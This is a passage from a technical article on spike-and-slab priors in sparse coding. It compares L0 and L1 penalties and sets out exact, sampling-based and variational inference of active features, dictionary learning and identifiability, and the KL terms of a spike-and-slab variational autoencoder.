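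*Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) describes the same problem in regression, where a Laplace prior pulls relevant coefficients towards zero but leaves irrelevant ones a substantial probability of being far from it. In *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014) call the full posterior behind the lasso (L1-penalized regression) "a useless object". The lasso needs a large β to push most coefficients to zero, but with that β it can't distinguish truly small coefficients from the rest. Their prior separates the number of non-zero coefficients from their sizes, and they prove that its posterior concentrates around the true sparse coefficients under suitable conditions on the data.

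Samples from the Laplace distribution are not even approximately sparse. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, derive how much of a long vector's squared length remains after removing its largest entries. If the entries are independent Laplace draws and we remove the largest fraction κ, the share that remains is

1 − κ(1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ ln²(1/κ)).

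For κ = 0.01, the largest 1% of entries account for only 16% of the squared length, and the remaining entries account for the other 84%. Under a spike-and-slab prior with ρ = 0.01, the largest 1% account for nearly all of the squared length.

This result also weakens a common argument against L1, that the penalty is wrong because the data don't follow a Laplace distribution. Gribonval and colleagues point out that L1 minimisation doesn't require them to. Without noise and with enough random measurements, it recovers truly sparse vectors exactly, whatever the sizes of their non-zero entries, but it performs poorly on vectors drawn from a Laplace distribution. So L1 can be good at finding the zeros in spike-and-slab data, even though the Laplace prior describes those data badly. With noise, however, its estimates are still shrunk towards zero.

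### Deriving an L0 penalty

We can also look for the most probable state under a spike-and-slab prior, which leads to a penalty on the number of active features. With the gate h and magnitude s as separate variables, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

(y − hs)²/2σ² + h log((1 − ρ)/ρ) + s²/2τ².

If the gate is closed, the magnitude doesn't affect the fit, so the cheapest choice is s = 0. An active feature with z = s therefore adds

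log((1 − ρ)/ρ) + z²/2τ²

to the total, and an inactive one adds nothing. With many features, the first part becomes a fixed charge for each non-zero activation, which is an L0 penalty. The second is a *ridge* penalty, a charge on squared strength.

Polson and Sun (2017), in *Bayesian l0 Regularized Least Squares*, show that the ridge part becomes negligible when the slab is much wider than the noise. The objective is then the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of 2σ² log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for each active feature, which is 9.2 in the example. The penalty is positive only if ρ is below 1/2. *Probabilistic Best Subset Selection via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) also finds that a wide slab makes MAP estimation nearly the same as choosing the best-fitting subset of variables.

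Opening a single feature's gate with s = 0.9y improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty when 0.45y² exceeds 4.60, that is, when |y| exceeds 3.20. This cut-off is lower than the 3.57 at which the feature becomes more likely to be present than absent. If |y| is just above 3.20, the feature counts as active even though γ, the probability that it is present, is only 0.24.

The difference arises because the mode depends only on the heights of the peaks, while a probability also depends on their widths. When the gate is closed, the data don't constrain s, so it keeps its prior standard deviation of 3. When the gate is open, observing y reduces the standard deviation to 0.95. The open-gate peak is therefore narrower by a factor of √10, and the log of this factor is the missing term, ½ log(1 + τ²/σ²) = 1.15.

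The table compares the estimates in the example, with the soft threshold set to a cut-off of 3.57.

| Observation y | γ | Posterior mean | Posterior median | Joint mode | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 0.37 | 1.12 | 0 | 3.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 2.92 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 4.48 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 1.43 |
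| 10 | 1.000 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 6.43 |

*Statistical Challenges with High Dimensionality* lists three properties that a good penalty should give an estimate: exact zeros for small coefficients, little bias for large ones, and no sudden jumps. Soft thresholding biases large coefficients too much, and hard thresholding produces jumps. The joint mode also jumps, since a tiny change in the activation vector at the cut-off can move a feature's estimate from 0 to 2.88. The posterior median gives exact zeros without jumps, and with a heavier-tailed slab it also has limited bias for large coefficients.

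Polson and Sun note that statisticians often want a very wide slab because it removes the ridge penalty and most of the shrinkage. As the slab widens, the joint mode's cut-off approaches 3.03, but the even-odds cut-off keeps rising, to 4.00 when the slab's standard deviation is 30 and 4.54 when it is 300. It rises because a very wide slab puts most of its probability on very large strengths, which makes a moderate observation look more like noise. Using γ therefore requires a realistic slab width, even if the L0 estimate hardly depends on it.

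### The most probable value depends on how we write the prior

In the derivation above, the slab's normalising constant appeared whether the gate was open or closed, so it cancelled. It doesn't cancel if we describe the same prior directly as a distribution over z, with a density of 1 − ρ at zero and ρg(z) elsewhere. Each active feature then costs

log((1 − ρ)/ρ) + ½ log(2πτ²) + z²/2τ².

The extra term is 2.02 in the example, and it raises the cut-off from 3.20 to 3.83. Yen (2010), in *A majorization-minimization approach to variable selection using spike and slab priors*, includes this term in the penalty, but Polson and Sun leave it out. Both describe their result as the MAP estimate under a spike-and-slab prior with a Gaussian slab. In the example, an observation of 3.5 would be active under Polson and Sun's penalty but inactive under Yen's.

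This term also makes the MAP estimate depend on the units. In units a tenth as large, τ is ten times bigger, and the penalty for each active feature rises by log 10, or 2.30. The cut-off is then 4.45 in the original units, so an observation of 4 no longer counts as active. In units a thousand times larger than the original ones, the penalty becomes negative, and every non-zero observation counts as active.

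The posterior inclusion probability γ has neither problem. Its formula contains only ρ and the ratios τ²/σ² and y²/σ², which stay the same when the units change. γ is also the same whether we use gates and magnitudes or a distribution over z, because both give the same total probability to z = 0. For an observation of 4, γ is 0.81 in every case.

This ambiguity does little harm when an L0 penalty is chosen by trial and error, because tuning compensates for the extra constant. It matters when someone infers ρ from a penalty or calculates a penalty from a believed value of ρ. In the example, a penalty of 6.61 per active feature corresponds to ρ = 0.01 with the extra term and ρ = 0.0013 without it.

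### When a point estimate is enough

The choice of estimate matters little when strengths are large compared with the noise. If we reduce the noise standard deviation in the example from 1 to 0.1, the three cut-offs fall to 0.30 for the joint mode, 0.36 for the mode over z and 0.40 for even odds. Only about 2.6% of present features produce an observation between the lowest and highest cut-offs, compared with 8.7% before. For nearly every input, γ is close to 0 or 1, and a single value describes the posterior well.

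Polson and Sun tested a case like this in regression, with little noise and 100 correlated variables, ten of which had non-zero coefficients. An approximate search for the L0 solution estimated the coefficients about as accurately as the posterior mean of a spike-and-slab model. Both methods also selected the right variables far more reliably than the lasso, which included many irrelevant ones. The L0 search took about 0.01 seconds and sampling the full posterior took about 10 seconds, so the L0 search was the better choice if one only wanted the coefficients.

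An accurate point estimate doesn't guarantee an accurate posterior, though. Bai and colleagues note that the posterior mode and the full posterior can approach the truth at different rates as the data grow. The lasso's estimates, for example, are often good but its posterior is not, which is why Castillo and colleagues call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". Anyone who wants to state how certain a feature's presence is needs to check the probabilities themselves, because a low reconstruction error doesn't show that they are accurate.

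Point estimates can also mislead when we add them up over many inputs. In the original example, with a noise variance of 1, the feature is present on 1% of inputs, but γ exceeds 1/2 on only about 0.3%, so counting those inputs would underestimate how common the feature is. If the prior is correct, the average of γ over all inputs is exactly 1%, because the many small probabilities account for the faint cases that the cut-off misses.

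## How are the active features and the dictionary inferred when features overlap?

When feature directions overlap, the dot product w·(x − b) also picks up part of every other feature that is present, so we have to compare whole *active sets*, meaning combinations of features whose gates are open. A dictionary of n features has 2ⁿ possible active sets, which is 1,024 for ten features and about 10¹²³³ for 4,096.

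### Explaining away

Suppose the directions of two features, w₁ and w₂, have an inner product of 0.8, and x − b is exactly 5w₁. The dot products of x − b with w₁ and w₂ are then 5 and 4. With ρ = 0.01, σ² = 1 and τ² = 9, as in the earlier example, feature 2 judged alone would have a γ of 0.81, although it contributed nothing to x − b.

To judge the features together, we compute a weight for each active set A. Once we fix the gates, the activation vector is a sum of Gaussians, so it has a Gaussian density with mean zero (after subtracting b) and covariance

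C_A = σ²I + τ²W_A W_Aᵀ,

where W_A contains only the dictionary columns in A. The posterior probability of A is its prior probability times this density, divided by the sum of the same product over all sets. Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012), in *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, derive the general version, in which the slabs can have non-zero means. The formula has already averaged over the magnitudes, so only the choice of gates remains.

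| Active set | Prior probability | Density of x, relative to the empty set | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Feature 1 only | 0.0099 | 24,300 | 97.4% |
| Feature 2 only | 0.0099 | 424 | 1.7% |
| Both | 0.0001 | 12,900 | 0.5% |

Adding up the posterior probabilities of the sets that contain each feature gives γ = 0.98 for feature 1 and 0.02 for feature 2. The value for feature 2 fell from 0.81 because feature 1 accounts for the evidence that seemed to favour feature 2, an effect called *explaining away*.

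The density for both features is only about half the density for feature 1 alone, even though two features can always fit a vector at least as well as one. Two features with free magnitudes can produce a wider range of vectors, so each vector gets less probability. The prior then divides the weight of the two-feature set by a further 99.

In other cases, the posterior is spread across several sets of features. If both features are present with strength 5, each dot product is 9. The set with both features has a probability of 46%, and each feature alone has 27%. A single feature with a large strength explains the activation except for a remainder three noise standard deviations long. Under the noise model, a remainder of that size is about 90 times less probable than none, which is close to the factor of 99 by which adding a second feature lowers the prior probability.

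In this case γ is 0.73 for both features, but these values don't show how the two gates depend on each other. If the gates were independent, the chance that both features are absent would be 7%. The true chance is practically zero, because at least one feature must be active to produce such a long vector. The posterior has three separate peaks, near strengths of (8.1, 0), (0, 8.1) and (4.7, 4.7). Sheikh and colleagues note that the number of peaks can grow exponentially with the number of features, whereas a Laplace prior gives a posterior with a single peak. This is the main reason inference is harder with a spike-and-slab prior than with an L1 penalty.

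### Enumerating every set

For small dictionaries, the sum over every possible set of active features can be computed in full. Lücke and Sheikh (2011), in *Closed-form EM for Sparse Coding and its Application to Source Separation*, combined this sum with *expectation-maximisation* (EM). EM alternates between an E-step, which computes the posterior for each input under the current parameters, and an M-step, which changes the parameters to fit those posteriors. With Gaussian slabs and Gaussian noise, both steps have exact formulas, and no round can lower the probability of the data.

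EM can still stop at a local optimum, but when Lücke and Sheikh ran it 250 times on 500 points from a model with two features in two dimensions, it recovered the true parameters every time. They also tested it on data generated with a Cauchy prior instead of a spike-and-slab one. With four features in four dimensions, 91 of 100 runs reached a high likelihood and recovered the feature directions accurately. EM can therefore find the right directions even when the feature strengths don't follow the assumed prior.

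Each additional feature doubles the computation required, which restricts enumeration to tasks such as separating a handful of mixed audio signals. Every method for larger dictionaries replaces the full sum with a calculation that requires less computation.

### Sampling the gates

Gibbs sampling visits active sets in proportion to their posterior probability instead of listing them all. In the example with x − b = 5w₁, suppose the sampler starts with only feature 2 present. It resamples gate 1 by comparing the posterior probabilities of "both" and "feature 2 only", and opens the gate with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1.7), or about 0.23. Once both gates are open, resampling gate 2 closes it with probability 0.995. Over many such steps, the fraction of time a gate is open estimates its γ.

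In *Learning sparse codes with a mixture-of-Gaussians prior*, Olshausen and Millman (2000) sampled gates this way for 8 × 8 patches of natural images, with 128 features for 64 pixels. They had noticed that coefficients learned under a Cauchy prior seemed to occupy two states, one near zero and one spread over larger values. Their "inactive" state is a narrow Gaussian rather than an exact zero. In *Learning Sparse Multiscale Image Representations*, Sallee and Olshausen (2002) later used a point mass at zero. Zhou and colleagues (2009) also used Gibbs sampling, with a beta process prior on the gates.

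Averaging over the magnitudes before choosing a gate keeps the sampler from getting stuck at zero, the problem described earlier. It also means each choice takes little computation. Olshausen and Millman needed a slower update, with computation proportional to n², only when a gate changed, which was rare under a sparse prior. For each image, they ran 10 initial passes through the gates, then collected averages over 40 more.

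Given enough time, the sampler's averages approach the exact posterior. But no fixed number of passes guarantees that it has visited every important peak, and moving between peaks may require passing through improbable sets of active features. Training also requires sampling again for every input each time the dictionary changes. Sheikh and colleagues wrote in 2012 that sampling methods had not yet scaled to dictionaries as large as those that faster approximations could handle.

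### Shortlisting active sets

Sheikh and colleagues keep the exact weights but sum over far fewer sets. For each input, they first score every feature by the density the activation vector would have if only that feature were present. They leave ρ out of the score to avoid disadvantaging rare features. They then sum over all sets of top-scoring features up to a chosen size, plus every single-feature set.

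In one image-denoising experiment with 256 features, the approximation summed over sets of up to three features from a shortlist of 18, plus each of the other 238 features on its own. This gave 1,226 sets, compared with about 10⁷⁷ in the full sum. The approximation preserves both explaining away among the shortlisted features and the separate peaks of the posterior. In tests with 10 or 12 features, few enough to compute the exact posterior, the selected sets held more than 99% of the posterior probability on average.

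This accuracy depends on few features being present at once. The largest sets in the experiments had ten members. If a dictionary of 10,000 features has 100 present on a typical input, a limit of ten excludes the correct active set, and a limit of 100 allows too many combinations to evaluate. The score is also computed for one feature at a time, so it can miss a feature whose contribution is masked by others.

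### Variational inference

A *variational* method chooses a simpler distribution Q over the gates and magnitudes and adjusts it to resemble the posterior. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(Q/posterior) under Q. Since

log p(x) − KL(Q ‖ posterior)

can never exceed log p(x), it is a lower bound on how well the model explains the input. Variational EM raises this bound in both steps, first by improving Q and then by improving the parameters.

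The usual simplification is to treat features as independent in the posterior, so that Q is a product of one factor Q(h_i, s_i) per feature. Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla (2011), in *Spike and Slab Variational Inference for Multi-Task and Multiple Kernel Learning*, and Goodfellow and colleagues developed this approach separately. Each update uses the earlier single-feature formula for γ, but with y replaced by a residual,

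r_i = w_i·(x − b − Σ_{j≠i} γ_j m_j w_j),

where m_j is the mean strength of feature j if it is present. The *Supplementary material* to Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla's paper writes out the full formula. Features therefore still compete, but each one responds only to the average contribution of the others.

In the example with x − b = 5w₁, suppose we update feature 2 first. Its γ starts at 0.81, because nothing else yet accounts for the vector. As we alternate between the two features, feature 2's γ falls to 0.72, 0.58, 0.15 and 0.004. The approximation identifies the right feature, but its final values of 0.996 for feature 1 and 0.003 for feature 2 are closer to 1 and 0 than the exact values of 0.979 and 0.022.

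The product distribution Q does much worse when both features are present with strength 5. If we start with both strengths at zero and update feature 1 first, the method settles on γ = 1.00 for feature 1 and 0.06 for feature 2. Updating feature 2 first swaps these values, and other starting points lead to about 1.00 for both. The exact value is 0.73 for each. The KL divergence strongly penalises Q for giving probability to sets that the posterior rules out, but only mildly for missing a peak, so Q tends to fit one peak and miss the rest.

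### Why each gate stays with its magnitude

A simpler Q, with the form Q(h_i)Q(s_i), would also make each gate independent of its own magnitude. This causes a problem even with one feature, because a single Gaussian Q(s_i) has to approximate the magnitude's distribution both when the gate is closed and when it is open. At y = 4, the first has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the second has mean 3.6 and standard deviation 0.95.

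The exact γ at y = 4 is 0.81. The fully separated method gives 0.94 when it starts from an open gate, but about 0.0001 when it starts from γ = 0.01, because the magnitude stays spread around zero and opening the gate then appears to worsen the fit. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, Q(s_i) can never change once Q(h_i = 1) reaches zero. If Q models the gate and magnitude jointly, it can have a separate magnitude distribution for each gate state, and the answer for a single feature is exact.

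Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla compared the two choices in a regression on Boston house prices, with 13 input variables and 456 training examples. They measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between the 13 posterior means and those from a very long Gibbs run. When the starting probabilities were random values between 0 and 1, the average error was 0.21 with paired gates and magnitudes and 0.92 with separate ones. When each probability started at exactly 0 or 1, the average error was 0.20 with paired ones and 1.88 with separate ones. They held the prior's parameters fixed, so differences in learning them can't explain the gap.

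Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla suggest message passing as another way to fit the paired distribution. They name belief propagation and expectation propagation, in which each part of the model repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of what it implies about the variables they share. For a dictionary, these summaries would pass between the features and the entries of the activation vector. The summaries take little computation, but when every feature affects many entries, a summary can return to its source and be counted as new evidence. The iterations may then fail to converge or give inaccurate probabilities. The versions that Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla cite also assume an approximation with one peak.

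### Spike-and-slab sparse coding

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to use the model for object recognition, which required much larger dictionaries and datasets. Their model, *spike-and-slab sparse coding* (S3C), is the one introduced earlier, in which every feature has its own gate probability, slab mean and slab variance. The noise variance may also differ between entries of the input.

Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla update one feature at a time. This never lowers the bound, but it is slow for thousands of features. A graphics processor can update all features at once, but each update then uses the other features' old values. Suppose three features are present and their directions have pairwise inner products of 0.8. If all three strengths are too high by the same amount, each update subtracts the other two overestimates and leaves its feature's strength too low. In the running example, the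 error changes sign and grows by 44% each round.

Goodfellow and colleagues used two remedies. They *damped* the updates, moving each value only part of the way to its new target. In this example, moving halfway would shrink the error to 22% of its previous size each round. They also *clipped* a magnitude's target to at most half the current size whenever the target and the current value had opposite signs. Without clipping, magnitudes that inhibit one another could grow without limit. Solving for the magnitudes by conjugate gradients instead was consistently slower and gave no better solutions. The algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds, for example 20, and a round is not guaranteed to improve the bound.

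In one trained model with 6,000 features, γ was below 0.01 in 99.7% of cases across 100 image patches, leaving about 18 features per patch above that threshold. The number of active features first rose as the algorithm processed the patch, then fell as similar features explained one another away, much as happened to feature 2 in the example.

Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of feature model in which the gates are independent once the input is known, so similar features turn on together. They cite a finding by Coates and Ng that a dictionary learned by one of these machines classifies images better when sparse coding infers the activations than when the machine does. A good dictionary can therefore give poor activations if the inference leaves out competition between features.

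### What the image experiments measured

All the classification experiments used nearly the same procedure. Goodfellow and colleagues learned features from unlabelled 6 × 6 patches of small colour photographs. For every patch of an image, they computed each feature's γ, the probability that the feature is present. They averaged these probabilities within each cell of a 3 × 3 grid and trained a linear classifier on the averages, without the features' magnitudes. With 1,600 features, each image gave 14,400 numbers.

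CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. S3C features gave a test accuracy of 78.3% ± 0.9, compared with 78.8% for ordinary sparse coding and 76.7% for a spike-and-slab Boltzmann machine, both with similar margins. A simpler method that thresholds dot products reached 81.5%. So with plenty of labels, the spike-and-slab prior gave no advantage over the L1 penalty used in ordinary sparse coding. An earlier version of the work, *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (2012), reports 76.2% with a 2 × 2 grid, so the choice of grid alone changed the result by about two points.

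S3C did better when labels were scarce. With only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, it outperformed both sparse coding and thresholding over a wide range of training-set sizes, although with very few labels the results were too noisy to separate it from sparse coding. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. The table gives cross-validation accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images. "Thresholding" means thresholded dot products with a dictionary learned by a method called OMP-1.

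| Method | Features | Grid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3C | 1,600 | 3 × 3 | 51.3% |
| Sparse coding | 1,600 | 2 × 2 | 48.4% |
| Sparse coding | 800 | 3 × 3 | 48.7% |
| Thresholding | 1,600 | 2 × 2 | 49.1% |
| Thresholding | 800 | 3 × 3 | 47.1% |

The other methods split every feature into a positive and a negative part, so the grids differ to keep the number of inputs to the classifier similar. Goodfellow and colleagues tried only one setting for S3C but several for the other methods, which makes the comparison conservative. With a richer set of grids, S3C reached 53.7% on the test set. The best published result was 54.8%, from a method that learned how to combine image regions.

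Goodfellow and colleagues also won a transfer-learning competition at a 2011 workshop with an accuracy of 48.6%. The competition provided 100,000 unlabelled images, 50,000 labelled images from 100 classes that were not in the test, and only 120 labelled images from the ten test classes. They ignored the 50,000 labels because techniques that used them did worse in validation on the 120 examples.

These results support the hypothesis that spike-and-slab features make a classifier less prone to overfitting. They provide little evidence about interpretability, because a classifier can combine thousands of features that have no clear meaning individually, and nobody checked whether a high γ corresponded to a property a person could name. The accuracies also don't show whether the probabilities were well calibrated, since a linear classifier can use a number that rises with the true probability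 almost as well as the probability itself.

### Learning the dictionary and the prior

The M-step takes the posterior averages from all inputs and treats them as data. Writing E for an average over an input's posterior, the updates for the prior in Sheikh and colleagues' derivation are

ρ_i = average of γ_i over all inputs,

μ_i = ΣE[z_i] / Σγ_i,

τ_i² = ΣE[z_i²] / Σγ_i − μ_i²,

where the sums run over inputs. Each inclusion probability becomes the feature's average presence, and the slab's mean and variance become those of its strength, counting an input more heavily when the feature is more likely to be there. The noise variance σ² is the average of E‖x − b − Wz‖², divided by the number of dimensions.

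The averages need to use γ itself rather than a yes-or-no decision. In the single-feature example, yes-or-no decisions would count the feature as active on only 0.3% of inputs instead of the true 1%. Setting ρ to 0.3% then raises the cut-off, so even fewer inputs pass. If we repeat this with the other parameters fixed, ρ falls to about 0.2%, a fifth of the true value.

The dictionary update is a form of least squares,

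W = (Σ(x − b)E[z]ᵀ)(ΣE[zzᵀ])⁻¹.

Unlike a single best guess for z, the matrix E[zzᵀ] includes the uncertainty about each strength and the dependence between features. Goodfellow and colleagues could have solved for the dictionary exactly, but found that small gradient steps on successive batches of data worked better.

A model that learns the inclusion probabilities ρ can also discard surplus features by setting their ρ to zero, as Lücke and Sheikh note of their own model. In an image experiment by Sheikh and colleagues, about 107 of 256 features ended with a ρ clearly above zero.

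Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla use the same slab variance and ρ for all features. They also infer a distribution over the dictionary, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues find a single best W. In their image experiments, each dictionary column can have a prior that makes neighbouring pixels similar. On a standard photograph of a house with heavy added noise, this prior raised the quality of the restored image from 26.1 to 28.1 decibels (higher means closer to the original).

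### How approximate inference distorts the dictionary

Variational EM chooses the dictionary with the highest lower bound, which is close to the true log probability only if Q nearly matches the posterior. When Q treats features as independent, this favours dictionaries with nearly perpendicular columns, whose features don't compete to explain the same input. Sheikh and colleagues tested for this bias by mixing recorded signals along directions increasingly far from perpendicular, then comparing their shortlisting method with Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla's. Shortlisting recovered the directions more accurately on two of three datasets, and the methods tied on the third, a set of brain recordings.

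Image denoising gives a more mixed result. The table shows the quality of the restored house photograph in decibels, with 64 features and no preference for smooth columns.

| Standard deviation of added noise | Independent features | Shortlisted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33.98 | 32.68 |
| 25 | 30.98 | 31.10 |
| 50 | 26.14 | 28.02 |

Shortlisting did worse when noise was low and much better when it was high. This makes sense because high noise leaves more doubt about which features are present, which makes an approximation that ignores most of that doubt less accurate. But the inference method may not account for the whole difference, because Sheikh and colleagues' model also gives each feature its own ρ and allows correlated magnitudes.

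Adding features widened the gap. Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla saw no significant gain beyond 64 features, whereas shortlisting with 256 features improved all three scores, to 33.78, 32.01 and 28.35. The bias towards perpendicular columns is a particular concern in superposition, where the dictionary has more features than dimensions, so some features must overlap.

### When does sparsity identify the dictionary?

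Even perfect inference would be of limited use if very different dictionaries explained the data equally well. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, because reordering the features, or doubling a column while halving its coefficient, leaves every activation vector unchanged. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) therefore defines a sparse coding as unique if every alternative differs from it only by such reordering and rescaling. If the columns have length one, only their order and signs remain ambiguous, as *Dictionary Identification* (2009) and *Local identifiability of l₁-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) both note. Requiring non-negative coefficients also fixes the signs.

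Without sparsity, the dictionary would be much more ambiguous. If every ρ is 1 and the slabs are Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the data are Gaussian, and Lücke and Sheikh's model reduces to probabilistic principal component analysis. Replacing W with WR, for any rotation R, then gives the same distribution. If features are rare, the data are no longer Gaussian. With two features and ρ = 0.1, for example, 95% of the inputs with any feature present have exactly one. Apart from noise, each of these inputs lies on one of two lines, whose directions are those of the dictionary elements.

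The first condition for a unique answer is that no activation vector has two different explanations that each use at most m features. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. A spark greater than 2m guarantees the condition, because subtracting one such explanation from the other would give a combination of at most 2m columns that adds up to zero. The three directions in a plane have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers one present feature but not two. In the earlier example with a Gaussian slab, strengths (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) gave the same vector.

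Computing the spark is NP-hard, so a common substitute is the *coherence* c, the largest absolute inner product between two columns. Codes with m features are unique if (2m − 1)c < 1. The weaker condition given in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), (m − 1)c < 1, is not sufficient. The three directions in a plane satisfy it with c = 1/2 and m = 2, but their two-feature codes are not unique.

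The coherence test is very strict for the dictionaries used on language models. With 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions, c is at least 0.041 for any arrangement of the columns, so the test covers at most 12 present features. If ρ were 0.01, an input would have 41 on average. A single pair of columns with an inner product of 0.8 lowers the limit to one feature. Because this is a worst-case guarantee, most codes with many more present features may still be unique, but the test can't show that they are.

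Learning W as well as z also requires enough varied data. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016) proves that

N = n(m − 1)·C(n, m) + n

suitable inputs can determine a dictionary of n features with m present at a time, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m features from n. The error in the recovered dictionary is at most proportional to the noise. For ten features with two present at a time, N is 460. For 4,096 features with ten present, it is about 10³⁴, far beyond the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used. The theorem also needs an upper limit on the size of the learned dictionary. Without one, a dictionary with a separate column for every training vector would explain each of them with a single feature.

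Identifying the dictionary takes much less data if the active sets are assumed to be random. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) summarises results in which the number of samples needed grows only as n log n, if the number of features present grows no faster than √n. These results, like the recent identifiability proofs discussed in *BLISS* (2026), are for complete dictionaries, which have no more features than dimensions. They therefore don't cover superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions.

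*Dictionary Identification* distinguishes between proving that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 objective and proving that the objective has no other local minima. Some theorems prove only the first, which means that training will stay at the true dictionary if it starts close enough, but could still stop at a wrong one otherwise. The paper also drops earlier work's assumption that inputs are perfectly sparse, which it calls unrealistic.

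*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* describes a 2025 result about SAEs whose encoders keep exactly the k largest activations. If such an SAE has exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error, its dictionary has a spark above 2k, so its features are unique up to order and scale. The theorem doesn't directly apply to SAEs trained on language models, because they always leave some reconstruction error.

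Experiments on synthetic data, where the true dictionary is known, are encouraging but small. Sheikh and colleagues generated data from ten features in ten dimensions and increased the number of inputs from 1,000 to 512,000. The error in the learned directions fell steadily towards zero for both the exact method and shortlisting. When the true strengths followed a Laplace distribution instead, more data still reduced the error, but it stayed higher. They drew the gates independently, whereas real features may not be independent, and used no more features than dimensions. The dictionaries they learned for denoising photographs had more features than pixels, but there is no true dictionary to compare them with.

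## How can a neural encoder infer gates and magnitudes in one pass?

Goodfellow and colleagues refined each patch's posterior over a series of rounds, and had to start again whenever the dictionary changed. *Amortised inference* instead trains one encoder network on all the inputs to output an approximate posterior for any of them in a single pass. *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (Fallah and Rozell, 2022) takes this approach because finding sparse codes for the inner layers of a deep network normally requires an iterative minimisation at every training step.

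### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling's *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution instead of a single code. In the usual version, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each *latent*, the VAE's counterpart of a feature activation. Training draws a sample z from this distribution Q, passes it through the decoder, and adjusts both networks to raise

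E_Q[log p(x|z)] − KL(Q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

This is the lower bound on log p(x) from variational EM, rearranged. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. With Gaussian noise, it is the average of −‖x − x̂‖²/2σ², plus a constant. The second term penalizes departures from the prior.

The *reparameterisation trick* lets gradients flow from the loss back to the encoder through a Gaussian sample, even though the sample is random. We write the sample as z = μ + νε, where ε is a standard normal variable that doesn't depend on the network. We can then differentiate the loss with respect to μ and ν.

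An ordinary VAE has a standard normal prior, so its latents are never exactly zero.

### What the bound charges for a present feature

In a spike-and-slab version, the encoder outputs three numbers per feature: the probability γ that the feature is present, and the mean μ and standard deviation ν of its strength if it is present. Q then puts probability 1 − γ on zero and spreads the remaining γ over the density N(μ, ν²). The prior has the same form, with ρ in place of γ and N(0, τ²) in place of N(μ, ν²).

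The divergence is the average, under Q, of the log of Q's density divided by the prior's. At zero both have a point mass, which contributes

(1 − γ) log((1 − γ)/(1 − ρ)).

Away from zero, only the continuous parts count, and the ratio is γN(μ, ν²)/ρN(0, τ²). Averaging its logarithm gives γ log(γ/ρ) plus γ times the divergence between the two Gaussians. There are no cross terms, because a draw from a continuous density has no chance of landing exactly on zero. The total for one feature is

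γ log(γ/ρ) + (1 − γ) log((1 − γ)/(1 − ρ)) + γ KL(N(μ, ν²) ‖ N(0, τ²)),

where the Gaussian divergence is

log(τ/ν) + (μ² + ν²)/2τ² − 1/2.

*Variational Sparse Coding* (Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith, 2019) derives this result for any two spike-and-slab distributions with Gaussian slabs, but its printed formula omits the squares on some standard deviations. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (Solomon, Leburu and Chung, 2026) includes the squares in its formula, which is for a prior with τ = 1.

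With ρ = 0.01 and τ² = 9 as before, the encoder might output γ = 0.9, μ = 3 and ν = 0.1. The two gate terms are 0.9 log 90 = 4.05 and 0.1 log(0.1/0.99) = −0.23, which sum to 3.82 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The Gaussian divergence is 3.40 nats, and multiplying by γ gives 3.06. The total divergence for the feature is therefore 6.88 nats.

The gate part penalizes the surprising claim that a feature present on 1% of inputs is probably present here. The magnitude part mostly penalizes precision. It falls from 3.06 to 1.08 nats when ν = 0.95, the exact posterior's value for a noise variance of 1. An encoder gains by reporting a narrow distribution only if the reconstruction improves by more than the added penalty.

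The gate part can also be written as

γ log((1 − ρ)/ρ) − H(γ) − log(1 − ρ),

where H(γ) is the entropy of the gate, which is zero when γ is 0 or 1. The first term is the fixed charge per active feature from the L0 penalty derived earlier. The entropy term is a discount for admitting doubt, and the L0 penalty has no equivalent of it.

Each absent feature adds only 0.01 nats to the gate penalty when γ = 0. In a dictionary of 10,000 features with 100 certainly present, the total gate penalty is 560 nats, of which the 9,900 absent features contribute about 100.

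### Why a sampled gate blocks the gradient

The gate has no differentiable counterpart to z = μ + νε. We can sample it by drawing a uniform number u between 0 and 1 and opening the gate if u is below γ. But a tiny change in γ almost never changes the outcome, so the loss on any one sample is flat in γ except for a jump where γ crosses u.

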